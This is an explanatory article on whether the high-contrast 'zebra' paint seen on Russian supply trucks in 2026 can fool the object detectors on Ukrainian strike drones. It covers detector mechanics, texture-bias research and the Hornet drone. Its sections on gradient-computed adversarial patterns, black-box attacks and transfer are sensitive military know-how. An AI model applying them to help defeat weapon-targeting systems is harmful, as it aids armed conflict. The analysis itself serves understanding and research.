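# High-contrast camouflage against AI-guided drones: how painted patterns affect machine recognition of vehicles

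## How a drone's software recognises a vehicle

Since late May 2026, Russian supply trucks in occupied Ukraine have appeared with bold white stripes and swirls painted over their usual dark green. The paint seems meant to confuse the vision software of Ukrainian strike drones (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). Whether it could work depends on what the software computes from an image and how much of the attack the drone's crew leave to the software.

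A drone recognises vehicles with an object detector, a neural network that finds objects in an image and gives each one a box, a class (such as "truck") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The networks in particular strike drones are mostly secret, but much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on free software such as YOLOv8 ("You Only Look Once"), according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. This section uses YOLOv8 as its example because its workings are public.

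### From pixels to a box

A camera frame reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Standard YOLOv8 takes an image of 640 by 640 pixels, or a little over 1.2 million numbers. How much detail the image captures of a truck depends on the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 centimetres per pixel, an eight-metre truck is 80 pixels long. At 50 centimetres, it is 16 pixels long, and a stripe 30 centimetres wide blurs into its neighbours because it is narrower than a pixel.

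The first layer of the network passes small filters, typically three-by-three blocks of weights, over this grid. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel value under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the nine products. Suppose the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The sum is zero on an evenly lit patch of road. Where a dark door (brightness 20) meets a white stripe on its right (brightness 200), each of the three rows contributes 180 and the sum is 540. This filter therefore responds to upright edges, while others respond to edges at other angles or to colours. Each later layer runs its own filters over the results of the one before, until a single number deep in the network depends on a large part of the picture. Such a number may be high wherever there is something like a wheel arch or a cab, though it is often hard to tell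 what the deeper numbers represent.

Engineers set the network's weights by training it on thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around the vehicles and labelled them. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's boxes closer to the people's. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, says that a network comes to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with a label. The procedure does not distinguish features that paint can change from those built into the vehicle.

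For a 640-pixel frame, the YOLOv8 network outputs 8,400 candidate detections, spread over three grids of different fineness. Each candidate consists of four numbers that define a box, plus one score for each class of object. Nearly all of them are boxes around background such as bare road, with scores close to zero. The software discards every candidate whose best score is below a fixed limit, the confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes may surround the same truck, so a last step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it heavily. The final output for that truck might be a single box labelled "truck" with a score of 0.82.

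### What the threshold does

In an invented example, an unpainted truck scores 0.82, and the same truck with stripes, in the same place and light, scores 0.41. If the threshold is 0.5, the software reports the unpainted truck and discards the striped one, so later steps have no record of it. If the threshold is 0.35, the software reports both, and if it is 0.9, it reports neither. In those two cases the paint halves the score but doesn't change what the software reports.

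A low threshold causes false detections, since bushes, sheds and civilian vans also score 0.4. A crew might accept these if a person checks every box, but want a much higher threshold if the drone strikes by itself. The same paint could therefore work against one drone and fail against another that carries the same network, if their thresholds differ. Newdick gives no numbers but similarly writes that a vehicle with a distorted enough appearance may fall short of the threshold for a strike.

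The score is also a less even scale than it looks, and 0.41 does not mean a 41% chance that the object is a truck. The network first computes a raw sum *z* for each class and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A score of 0.82 corresponds to *z* ≈ 1.52 and a score of 0.41 to *z* ≈ −0.36, so the paint lowered the sum by about 1.88. If the drone comes nearer, so that the unpainted truck scores 0.97 (*z* ≈ 3.48), and the paint again lowers the sum by 1.88, the painted truck scores 0.83. The reduction will vary in practice, but the effect is likely to be similar, so paint that hides a vehicle in a marginal view may do little in a clear one.

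A drone's camera also captures a vehicle in many video frames. If the painted truck had a one-in-ten chance of passing the threshold in each frame, and the frames were independent, the chance of at least one detection over 20 frames would be 88%. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look much alike, and some systems may require several detections in a row before they react. Still, a test on single photographs can make paint look more effective than it would be over a whole flight.

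### Kinds of error

The network can make three kinds of error. It can miss the vehicle and draw no box, as with the truck that scored 0.41. It can draw the box in the right place but label it "bus", which matters if the crew have told the drone to look only for military trucks. It can also draw a box that doesn't fit the vehicle, such as one that covers the cab but leaves out the cargo bed, or one that takes in a shadow. Researchers measure the fit by dividing the area that the network's box and the true box share by the total area that the two cover. A box around only the front third of a truck scores 0.33, and tests commonly require at least 0.5.

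Some software also estimates the vehicle's heading or distance. If the vehicle's real length is known, the software can calculate distance by multiplying that length by the camera's focal length in pixels, then dividing by the vehicle's length in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an eight-metre truck that appears 20 pixels long is 400 metres away. If paint hides the tail and the box around the truck shrinks to 16 pixels, the estimate rises to 500 metres.

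Some of these errors matter more than others. Failing to detect the truck during the search may save it, while a slightly misplaced bounding box may make no difference, because the drone can correct it as it approaches.

### Where vision enters an attack

*How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) includes the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of how its mid-range drones, which attack supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front, find and strike targets. An operator flies the drone to a chosen square of the map, where the onboard computer takes over. The computer tracks the drone's position by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, and it searches the video for military equipment. When it recognises a valid target, it attaches a tracking marker and then steers the drone into a dive. The ministry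 does not mention the operator's consent, which other Ukrainian sources insist on. With that step included, the stages are search, classification, confirmation, tracking and final approach.

Paint is most likely to prevent recognition during search and classification, when the software relies on the detector alone and the truck is still small in the frame. Newdick presumes the painters were trying to counter the search rather than the drone's final approach.

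A person confirms the target, and to a person a zebra-striped truck is, if anything, more obvious than a green one. OSINTukraine (2025), relaying the German newspaper Bild, reports that the operator's screen shows green boxes around possible targets, purple boxes around those the software has already recognised, and red boxes once the operator has approved an attack. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that paint could still matter indirectly at this stage, because an operator overseeing several drones may look mainly at the boxes and could miss even a garish truck that doesn't have one.

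Tracking needs less recognition, and sometimes none. In the "last-mile targeting" that the Kyiv Independent describes, the pilot clicks on an object and the drone keeps heading for it after jamming has cut the radio link. Simpler trackers follow a patch of pixels, whatever it shows, and a bold pattern might even make the patch easier to follow. Newer ones use a neural network. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes vision modules for drones, says its software recognises the target and so keeps tracking it through shadows and tree lines, where pixel trackers fail. He says the modules raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%, though this is a manufacturer's preliminary figure. Because these newer trackers depend on recognition, paint could in principle affect them more. By the final approach, though, the vehicle fills much of the frame and shows many more cues than the paint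 can disturb.

### How much autonomy the drones have

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale. Machine vision could lock on to a target, but an operator generally had to pick it. One Ukrainian developer complained that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

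By August 2026 more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use on the Ukrainian front line, according to Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, in The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). Tsvok also said that the software that analyses battlefield video for Ukraine's command system detects roughly 70% of enemy hardware, in about 2.2 seconds. A strike drone has a smaller computer and may detect less. If the 70% figure is roughly right, detectors miss a good deal of equipment that has no special paint.

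TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* gives the most direct account of the drones that hunt trucks, through an interview with an officer of the First Corps Azov, the unit that began the campaign. Crews send drones to a stretch of road in "hunting mode". The software can recognise a type of target and engage it. The officer says the whole process can run without an operator, but the unit's policy is that an operator decides whether to engage. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation initiative, likewise told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike.

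Outsiders can hardly check such statements. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that a drone flying without a data link may leave no operator's log or video. The article also discusses a drone developer's claim that in about mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones cut their links, chose their own targets and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim.

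LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, and that its debris showed the drone had selected its target by itself. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian drones can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, using computer boards that cost about $100.

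Pilots still fly most drones, according to Hunder, in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*. In September 2026 McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judged that fully autonomous weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield. On the supply roads, it seems that software usually helps with the search and a person approves the strike. If so, paint would have to work against the software during the search, before the person looks.

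### Terms for patterns and tests

An ordinary pattern is paint, netting or markings that someone chose by eye or by custom, such as green and brown blotches on a tank. The striped trucks probably belong here, since the press accounts of them mention no computation. A computer program produces an optimised pattern, or adversarial camouflage, by altering the pattern step by step and keeping the changes that lower a network's score for the object carrying it. An example would be a printed sheet that lowers a car's score from 0.9 to 0.2 after thousands of such steps. Success with one kind of pattern is weak evidence that the other kind will work.

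The designer of an optimised pattern works in a white-box setting if they can inspect the inside of the network, as with a downloaded copy of YOLOv8. In a black-box setting they cannot, and may, for example, have only a device that shows the final detection boxes. Transfer is a pattern's effect on networks, or in physical conditions, that it was not computed for. For example, a pattern computed on a screen against YOLOv8 might also hide a real van from a different detector in the rain. Anyone who wants to defeat a secret network has to rely largely on transfer.

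The attack success rate is the share of previously recognised vehicles that a detector misses once the pattern is added. If a detector finds 160 of 200 plain trucks, and the pattern hides 48 of those 160, the rate is 30%. Some of those 48 may be missed because the pattern covers up the truck, whatever its design. Careful experiments therefore include a size-matched control, which is a plain or unoptimised marking of the same size. If a grey sheet of that size hides 36 of the 160, the pattern's design accounts for only about 12 of the 48.

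Mean average precision (mAP) is a score from 0 to 100 that combines how well a detector finds objects, places boxes around them and names their class. For each class, the tester ranks all detections by confidence and, at each true object in the list, calculates the share of detections so far that were correct. The average of those shares is the average precision, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Most versions also smooth the shares slightly. Suppose a test has one class and two trucks, and the software detects the first truck with a confidence of 0.90, mistakes a bush for a truck at 0.70, and detects the second truck at 0.60. The shares at the two trucks are 1/1 and 2/3, so the mAP is 83. If paint lowers the second truck's confidence to 0.41, the ranking and the mAP stay the same, but a drone with a confidence threshold of 0.5 no longer detects that truck. mAP can also fall without the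 drone losing any vehicles, so the size of the fall does not measure the share of vehicles hidden.

The term "out of distribution" applies mainly to ordinary patterns. It describes an image unlike those on which the network was trained, such as a zebra-striped truck for a network trained only on green ones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, used the term when explaining to RFE/RL why the Russian paint may work better than many people realise. An out-of-distribution image does not necessarily receive a low score, because a network may still recognise an unfamiliar truck by its wheels and outline.

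## Why contrasting paint could mislead a neural network

Paint could lower a detector's score for a truck in three ways. Stripes could obscure the edges, panel boundaries and shadows that the network's filters detect. The paint could make the truck unlike the trucks in the training images, even if every edge remained easy to find. Or a designer could have used a particular network's internals to compute a pattern that changes the pixels to which that network is most sensitive. One coat of paint might do more than one of these things, but the distinction matters because we should expect different results from each when engineers retrain the software or painters change the design.

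### Broken edges

On 30 May the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express said stripes on a KamAZ truck were meant to disrupt its outline, according to UNITED24 Media. A single row of pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), can show how this could work. An even simpler filter than the three-by-three one described earlier calculates the absolute difference in brightness between each pixel and the next.

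| Truck | Brightness along the row | Difference between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0 |
| Striped | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0 |

On the plain truck, a side panel of brightness 0.3 meets a shadow of 0.1, and the filter gives one response of 0.2, at the panel's edge. The other truck has white stripes of 0.9 on a dark base of 0.2. The filter gives four responses of 0.7 at the edges of the stripes, while the panel's edge is still in the data but gives the weakest response, only 0.1.

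The next layer takes these responses as input. Suppose one of its filters has learned to find a smooth panel that ends in a single edge, so it subtracts the first four responses from the fifth. The result is 0.2 for the plain truck and 0.1 − 2.8 = −2.7 for the striped one. Networks like YOLOv8 turn strongly negative sums into values near zero, so later layers receive almost no sign of a panel there.

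The network might still recognize the truck, because a real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and some will respond to wheels, windows or the dark gap under the chassis, which the paint may not cover. Stripes can also make an outline clearer. A plain panel of 0.3 in front of grass of 0.3 gives no edge, but a white stripe that stops at the edge of the panel gives a response of 0.6, and a column of these stripe ends traces the side of the truck.

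Neural networks can generally handle stripes. The standard public version of YOLOv8 was trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs whose 80 labelled classes include zebras, and it recognises zebras easily. Its later layers have learned which combinations of stripes, legs and outlines indicate a zebra. Stripes on a truck are a problem only if the network has learned to associate trucks with a different appearance.

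### Unfamiliar paint

Humphreys had this explanation in mind when he called the striped trucks out of distribution. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his group at the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, calls the underlying weakness "brittleness", meaning that the software often relies on very specific features of an object and can fail when they are missing.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new images of the same kind as the training images but fails on images that differ from them systematically. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement,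 but it did no better than guessing when the positions no longer matched the labels, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

In practice, networks that had mostly seen cows on grass failed to recognise a cow on a beach. A classifier that found pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly at new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital each scan came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

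A truck detector could go wrong in the same way. RFE/RL names forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol as obvious cues for software that searches for Russian vehicles. If nearly all the trucks in the training images are plain dark green, a network that detects large, even, dark-green blocks on roads will do well both in training and on test images from the same collection, so the engineers may not notice that it makes little use of the truck's shape.

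### Do networks recognise surfaces or shapes?

The effect of an unfamiliar surface depends on how much networks rely on surfaces to recognise objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on this. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) are built from sliding filters like those described above, and ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researchers made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one class of object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed each image briefly to ten people and gave it to four networks. The people and the networks had to choose among 16 classes, including "truck".

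When people named one of the two classes in the image, their answer matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the figure was only 22.1%, and for the other three networks it was between 17% and 43%. The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings, perhaps partly because these images look so little like photographs.

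Surface texture alone seems to have been enough for the training task. A modified network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show a whole animal or vehicle, included the right answer in its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then redrew the ImageNet images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. This network chose shape over texture 81% of the time, so the preference for texture came from the training images, not the network's design.

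They also used their networks as the first stage of an object detector. The detector's mAP was 70.7 with a network trained on ordinary images, 70.6 with one trained only on repainted images, and 75.1 with one trained on both and then a little more on ordinary images. This suggests that a detector does best with both kinds of cue.

Later work has raised doubts about the size of the texture preference. The elephant skin in the test images covers the background as well as the cat, so the images contain far more pixels of elephant skin than of cat outline. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background became more like the texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) likewise reports that the same networks get a higher shape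 score on the same shapes when the texture is removed from the background.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that people in the 2018 experiment clicked on silhouette icons to answer, which may have nudged them towards shape. They replaced the forced choice with a test that weakens one kind of information and measures how much accuracy remains, and gave it to both neural networks and twenty people. They smoothed away fine surface detail, turned images grey, or cut them into a grid and shuffled the squares. A three-by-three grid mainly destroys the overall shape, while a six-by-six grid also destroys local shape, such as the form of a wheel arch.

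With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture and 83% after the coarse shuffle, but only 28% after the fine shuffle. People kept 76% after the fine shuffle, as did CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. ResNet-50 kept 62% with a modern training recipe, and MobileNetV3, a small network of the sort that runs on phones, kept 22%. A drone's onboard computer is also small, so the MobileNetV3 result may be the most relevant, although the experiment did not include a drone's detector.

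If Burgert and colleagues are right, the explanation should put more emphasis on broken edges and less on unfamiliar surfaces. Bold stripes cut across local shapes such as door frames and wheel arches, and the older and smaller networks seem to rely most on local shape. But paint leaves the parts of a truck in place, whereas a shuffled grid moves them around, so paint should reduce accuracy a good deal less. Colour appears to matter less than local shape, since all the networks kept at least 86% of their accuracy on grey versions of the images. An unusual colour alone may therefore have little effect, though it could do more harm than removing colour.

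Networks may rely more on texture in images taken from above. Burgert and colleagues also trained networks on five collections of aerial and satellite images, and smoothing away the texture reduced the accuracy of these networks much more than that of ordinary image classifiers. However, the images were labeled by whole scenes, such as fields and residential areas, which are hard to define except by texture. A network trained to detect trucks from the air may not rely on texture as much.

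### Newer and larger networks

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the test with 6,000 images that each show only a shape or only a texture. It then measured how high each network ranked the correct label among all possible answers. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. Two families of large networks, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape. The more accurate networks in the study tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

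Some newer studies still find the older preference for texture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that traditional convolutional networks favour texture, while generative models, which learn to produce images as well as label them, rely much more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks rely mainly on texture, and that training with language shifts them markedly towards shape. Both studies used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, so the objections to the 2018 experiment may apply to them too. Most of the newer studies find that training strongly affects how much a network uses shape, and that networks trained with language use it more.

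The same holds for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of them on the original images with conflicting cues. When the models chose from a list of classes, 53% to 74% of their correct answers matched the shape, a far higher share than for ResNet-50 but lower than for people.

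In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) blended the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another, so each image had two possible answers. People chose the object that matched the coarse structure 79.5% of the time. Two Gemma 4 models did so 42% and 44% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 56% and InternVL3.5-8B 60%. Many of the preferences in the study differed even between sizes of the same model. A striped pattern that disturbs a truck's fine detail but not its coarse form might therefore affect one network and barely affect another.

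The study also suggests that an unusual appearance alone may not do much to mislead a network. The blended images were almost certainly unlike anything in the training data, yet the models typically named one of the objects in them well over 90% of the time. However, these were large models answering multiple-choice questions about centred objects, which is easier than finding a truck in a wide landscape.

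How paint affects a drone's neural network may also depend on how engineers fit the network onto a small computer. They often store its weights with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Kim and colleagues reduced ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2 and found that sensitivity to both shape and texture fell with the number of bits. If paint removes one of these cues, a heavily compressed detector may therefore be less able to rely on the other.

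### Detectors and objects with a new surface

Nearly all the work so far is on classification, where the object fills the picture and the network only has to name it. *Trapped in texture bias?* (Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the case of the trucks. The researchers tested 68 trained networks, most of which find objects and also trace their outlines, on the COCO validation images. In one version of the images, they replaced the surface of every labelled object with the style of a random painting but kept the object's outline and the background. None of the networks had trained on objects altered this way.

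Image processing alone, with no new style applied, reduced the networks' average precision to 72% of its original level. With the new surfaces at full strength, the networks kept 47% on average. The unfamiliar surfaces therefore accounted for a further drop of 25 percentage points, or about a third of what remained after processing. For large objects, the figures were 87% with processing alone and 56% with the new surfaces at full strength.

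The outline also mattered. When the researchers restyled the whole picture, so that objects could blend into their surroundings, the networks kept only 18% of their performance. Some of the extra loss may come from the changed background, but the result fits the idea that detectors use contours and do worse when those are hidden.

This is probably the best evidence that an unfamiliar surface can make a detector perform worse even when the surface wasn't computed to fool it. It likely overstates the effect of painting a truck, because the restyling also changed windows, wheels and other details inside the outline. Losing half the average precision also doesn't mean that the detector missed half the objects.

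Robustness varied a good deal between networks. YOLACT++, SOTR and SOLOv2 were more robust than the other designs, and deeper networks generally did better than shallow ones. Training length and the usual ways of varying the training images made little difference.

The results differed for small objects. When the whole picture was restyled, processing damage alone reduced their score to 19%, and the style at full strength reduced it to 4%. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the distinction between shape and texture may disappear when an object covers very few pixels. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than about 32 by 32 pixels, and a truck 16 pixels long is well within that limit. At that range, it may make little sense to ask whether the network recognizes the truck by its paint or its shape.

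### Patterns computed from the network

A painter can break up a vehicle's edges or use unfamiliar paint without knowing anything about the network, but a computed pattern is derived from the network. Once the weights are fixed, the network computes the score for a truck from the pixel values through a long but definite calculation. Calculus can therefore give the rate at which the score would change if any one red, green or blue value in the image rose slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient.

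Engineers use the same mathematics in training to adjust the network's weights and improve its answers. The designer of an adversarial pattern leaves the weights fixed and changes the image to make the answers worse. If the rate for a door pixel's red value is positive, slightly reducing the red will lower the score; if the rate is negative, slightly increasing the red will lower it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the simplest method of this kind, which moves every value by the same small step in whichever direction its gradient indicates will lower the score.

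Each change may have a tiny effect, but there are thousands of them and they all push the score the same way. The truck in the earlier example had a score of 0.82 and a raw sum *z* of 1.52. If it appears 80 pixels long and 25 high, it covers 2,000 pixels, or 6,000 values. Suppose that changing any one of these values by 0.1 moves *z* by 0.0005. If the designer changes all 6,000 in the harmful direction, *z* falls by 3.0 to −1.48 and the score drops to 0.19. If the designer makes changes of the same size in random directions, most of the effects cancel. *z* then typically shifts by about 0.04, and the score stays within about 0.01 of 0.82.

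So two patterns that look equally wild to a person can have very different effects on a network. Stripes could lower the score by more than this arithmetic for random speckle suggests, because large blocks of one colour act together on many filters. They would do so by cluttering edges or looking unfamiliar, since a painter who has never seen the network could match its gradient only by luck.

A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so the designer has to recalculate it as the pattern develops. Each calculation requires the network's weights. Yan and Yin describe what attackers can do without the weights. Attackers who can see confidence scores can try small changes and track which ones lower the score. If they see only the final category, each trial gives them much less information. If they have no access, they have to rely on transfer.

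### What each account predicts

Later evidence can help tell these explanations apart, because they imply different results when the network, the pattern or the viewing distance changes.

| What changes | Broken edges | Unfamiliar paint | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the network on painted vehicles | Partial recovery | Nearly full recovery for that paint | Much recovery against the old pattern, but a designer can compute a new one |
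| The drone carries a different network | Similar harm to most networks | Harm depends on the training images | Much less harm, unless the pattern transfers |
| The painters change the pattern | Little difference if contrast and stripe width stay the same | Harm returns after retraining | Harm mostly disappears unless they compute the new pattern too |
| The drone is farther away | Harm ends when the stripes blur together | Harm depends on the overall shade that remains | Harm fades outside the distances that the designer allowed for |

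Retraining should only partly fix the harm from broken edges, because the paint makes part of the truck's shape harder to detect. The network can learn to rely more on wheels and windows, but it cannot learn to find an edge that blends into the clutter. If the network fails only because the paint is unfamiliar, training it on enough new pictures should fix the problem. Humphreys expects something like this second case. He told RFE/RL that engineers would need thousands of images of vehicles in dazzle paint to retrain a classifier, after which the Russians could change the paint and the cycle would start again.

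That cycle depends on each new design being as unfamiliar to the network as the last one. It could end if engineers trained the network on so many different surfaces that it stopped relying on paint, much as the ResNet-50 trained on randomly repainted photographs came to rely on shape. This may be a drawback in a weapon, because a detector that ignores paint loses one of the cues that separate a military truck from a civilian one. Geert De Cubber, the Belgian specialist, told RFE/RL that a network trained to find military buses should not generalise to school buses.

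Engineers can retrain a network to resist computed patterns through adversarial training, in which they compute harmful changes to the training images and teach the network to give the right answer anyway. Yan and Yin regard this as an effective defence, including against patterns that transfer from other networks. The old pattern should then be much less effective, but a designer who obtains the retrained network's weights can use its gradient to compute a new one.

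Switching networks is an imperfect way to distinguish the effects of ordinary paint from those of a computed pattern. The results of Burgert and colleagues and of Theodoridis and colleagues indicate that networks vary widely in how they respond to disturbed shapes and surfaces, so ordinary paint should also hurt some detectors more than others. The differences between detectors should be much larger for a computed pattern, which should do the most harm to the network it was made for. A better test of the effect of unfamiliar paint would compare two copies of the same network, one trained on civilian trucks in many colours and the other only on green army trucks.

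Changing the pattern in a controlled way separates the explanations better. An experimenter could paint one truck bright pink all over, which is unfamiliar but adds no edges, and another in stripes of two greens common in the training images, which adds edges but no unfamiliar colours. If recognition drops as much for the pink truck as for a zebra-striped one, edges are probably not the cause. To test a computed pattern, the experimenter could cut it into squares and rearrange them, keeping the colours and the area covered the same. If the scrambled version works just as well, the computation has added little.

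Distance affects all of these mechanisms, because the stripes eventually blur together. If white stripes with a brightness of 0.9 and dark gaps of 0.2 cover equal areas, they blend to 0.55, so the truck looks pale grey and the extra edges disappear. A pale grey truck is unlikely to be unusual for a network trained on many civilian lorries, and against dark ground it may even stand out more than a green one. Close up, the stripes are sharp, but so are the wheels, cab and windows. If broken edges are the main cause, the stripes should therefore impair recognition most at some middle distance, where the camera can still separate them but captures few other details of the truck. Unfamiliar paint could still lower the score at close range, especially if the network has learned little about shape.

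## Striped trucks and other visual deception in the war in Ukraine

The public evidence about the striped trucks is mostly photographs, strike videos and interviews. Many of the people interviewed have a stake in the war, and the outside experts had little evidence besides the same photographs. This material shows what the paint looks like and what threats the painters probably faced, but it gives only hints about whether the paint works.

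### The first photographs

On 30 May 2026, Defense Express reported on a KamAZ truck painted in black and white stripes, according to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. The next day, *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), from the Russian outlet www1.ru, described stripes of varying width over nearly the whole vehicle and linked them to the Hornet, a US-made strike drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks. The article added that nobody had yet reported how well the paint worked. SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era ‘Dazzle’ Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026) gives the truck's location as unknown.

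By 1 June Newdick had pictures of Ural trucks as well as KamAZ ones, in at least two patterns. One has roughly straight zebra stripes and another has swirls that look like leaves. He could not tell whether the painters had put the white directly onto the dark green or had also added black.

Both patterns continue over the wheels and tyres. This could help because a detector that cannot make out the outline of the cargo bed might still recognise the truck by its wheels. When the truck is moving, though, the stripes on its tyres probably blur into an even grey ring, which still has the shape of a wheel.

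On 4 June RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might mean the patterns were already evolving. That seems doubtful, since Newdick had published both patterns three days earlier. Two workshops may instead have painted their trucks differently in the same week. The photographs also don't show how many trucks have the paint, and several could show the same vehicle.

Russian military bloggers supplied the explanation of the paint's purpose. One captioned a picture "An attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint from the France 24 Observers. Another identified the drone as the Hornet. The explanation is plausible and the timing fits, but it did not come from the people who did the painting.

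### The attacks on the supply roads

The paint appeared a few months into a Ukrainian campaign against trucks far behind the front. An officer of the First Corps Azov told TWZ that the unit began testing longer-range versions of the Hornet in early winter and used them in combat from about January or February 2026. He said drones that fly deeper destroy more cargo per hit because supplies travel in larger loads farther from the front. Soldiers carry them in backpacks near the front, while farther back they move by car, then by truck, then by long-haul lorry with a trailer. Deeper strikes also leave Russia with too large an area to defend, he said.

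On 5 May President Zelensky said that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 kilometres between February and April (Modern Ghana, *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, 2026). Three days later Azov published videos of burning trucks near Mariupol and said it was patrolling roads up to 160 kilometres behind the front (Militarnyi, *1st Azov Corps in Mariupol Begins Destroying Russian Logistics With Hornet Drones*, 2026). Oko Gora, a volunteer project, counted more than 60 burned trucks on two highways in three weeks of May (Charter 97, *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"*, 2026). Restrictions on cargo traffic along the main road to Crimea began on 21 May, nine days before the first report of stripes.

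Even if truck losses had fallen after May, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the paint, because the Russians were trying several other defences at the same time. In June the Azov officer described nets deep in the rear and men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads, though he said none of this was yet protecting the trucks. By July the Russians were also using mobile air-defence groups and short-range missile systems.

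### How the Hornet finds a truck

The Hornet is a polystyrene aircraft with a wingspan of about two metres and a reported price of $6,000. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded its maker, Perennial Autonomy, which publishes hardly any technical details. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) gives the fullest description, based on press reports and Russian examinations of wreckage.

By that account, the drone has one daylight camera facing forward and another facing down, and it usually flies along a road at a height of up to 200 metres. The software identifies objects in the video and shows the type of each on the operator's screen, and the operator chooses which to attack. The drone can lock on to a target from an average of 300 to 500 metres and then dives by itself. At its cruising speed of 100 to 120 kilometres per hour, it covers 400 metres in about 13 seconds. The software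 receives several hundred video frames in that time at ordinary frame rates, but the operator has little time to think. The lens and the sensor determine whether the stripes are still distinct at 400 metres, and Shumlianskyi gives no figures for either.

RFE/RL says the Hornet drone has been in service since spring 2026, while Shumlianskyi says since spring 2025. The Azov officer said in June that his unit had been receiving Hornets for almost a year, which fits the earlier date better. If the earlier date is right, the developers had a year of combat video of plain green trucks to train on before the first striped one appeared.

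Russian forces have taken a Hornet apart, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that they did not get the software that makes it work. This supports the assumption that the stripes are an ordinary pattern rather than one computed from the Hornet's own neural network.

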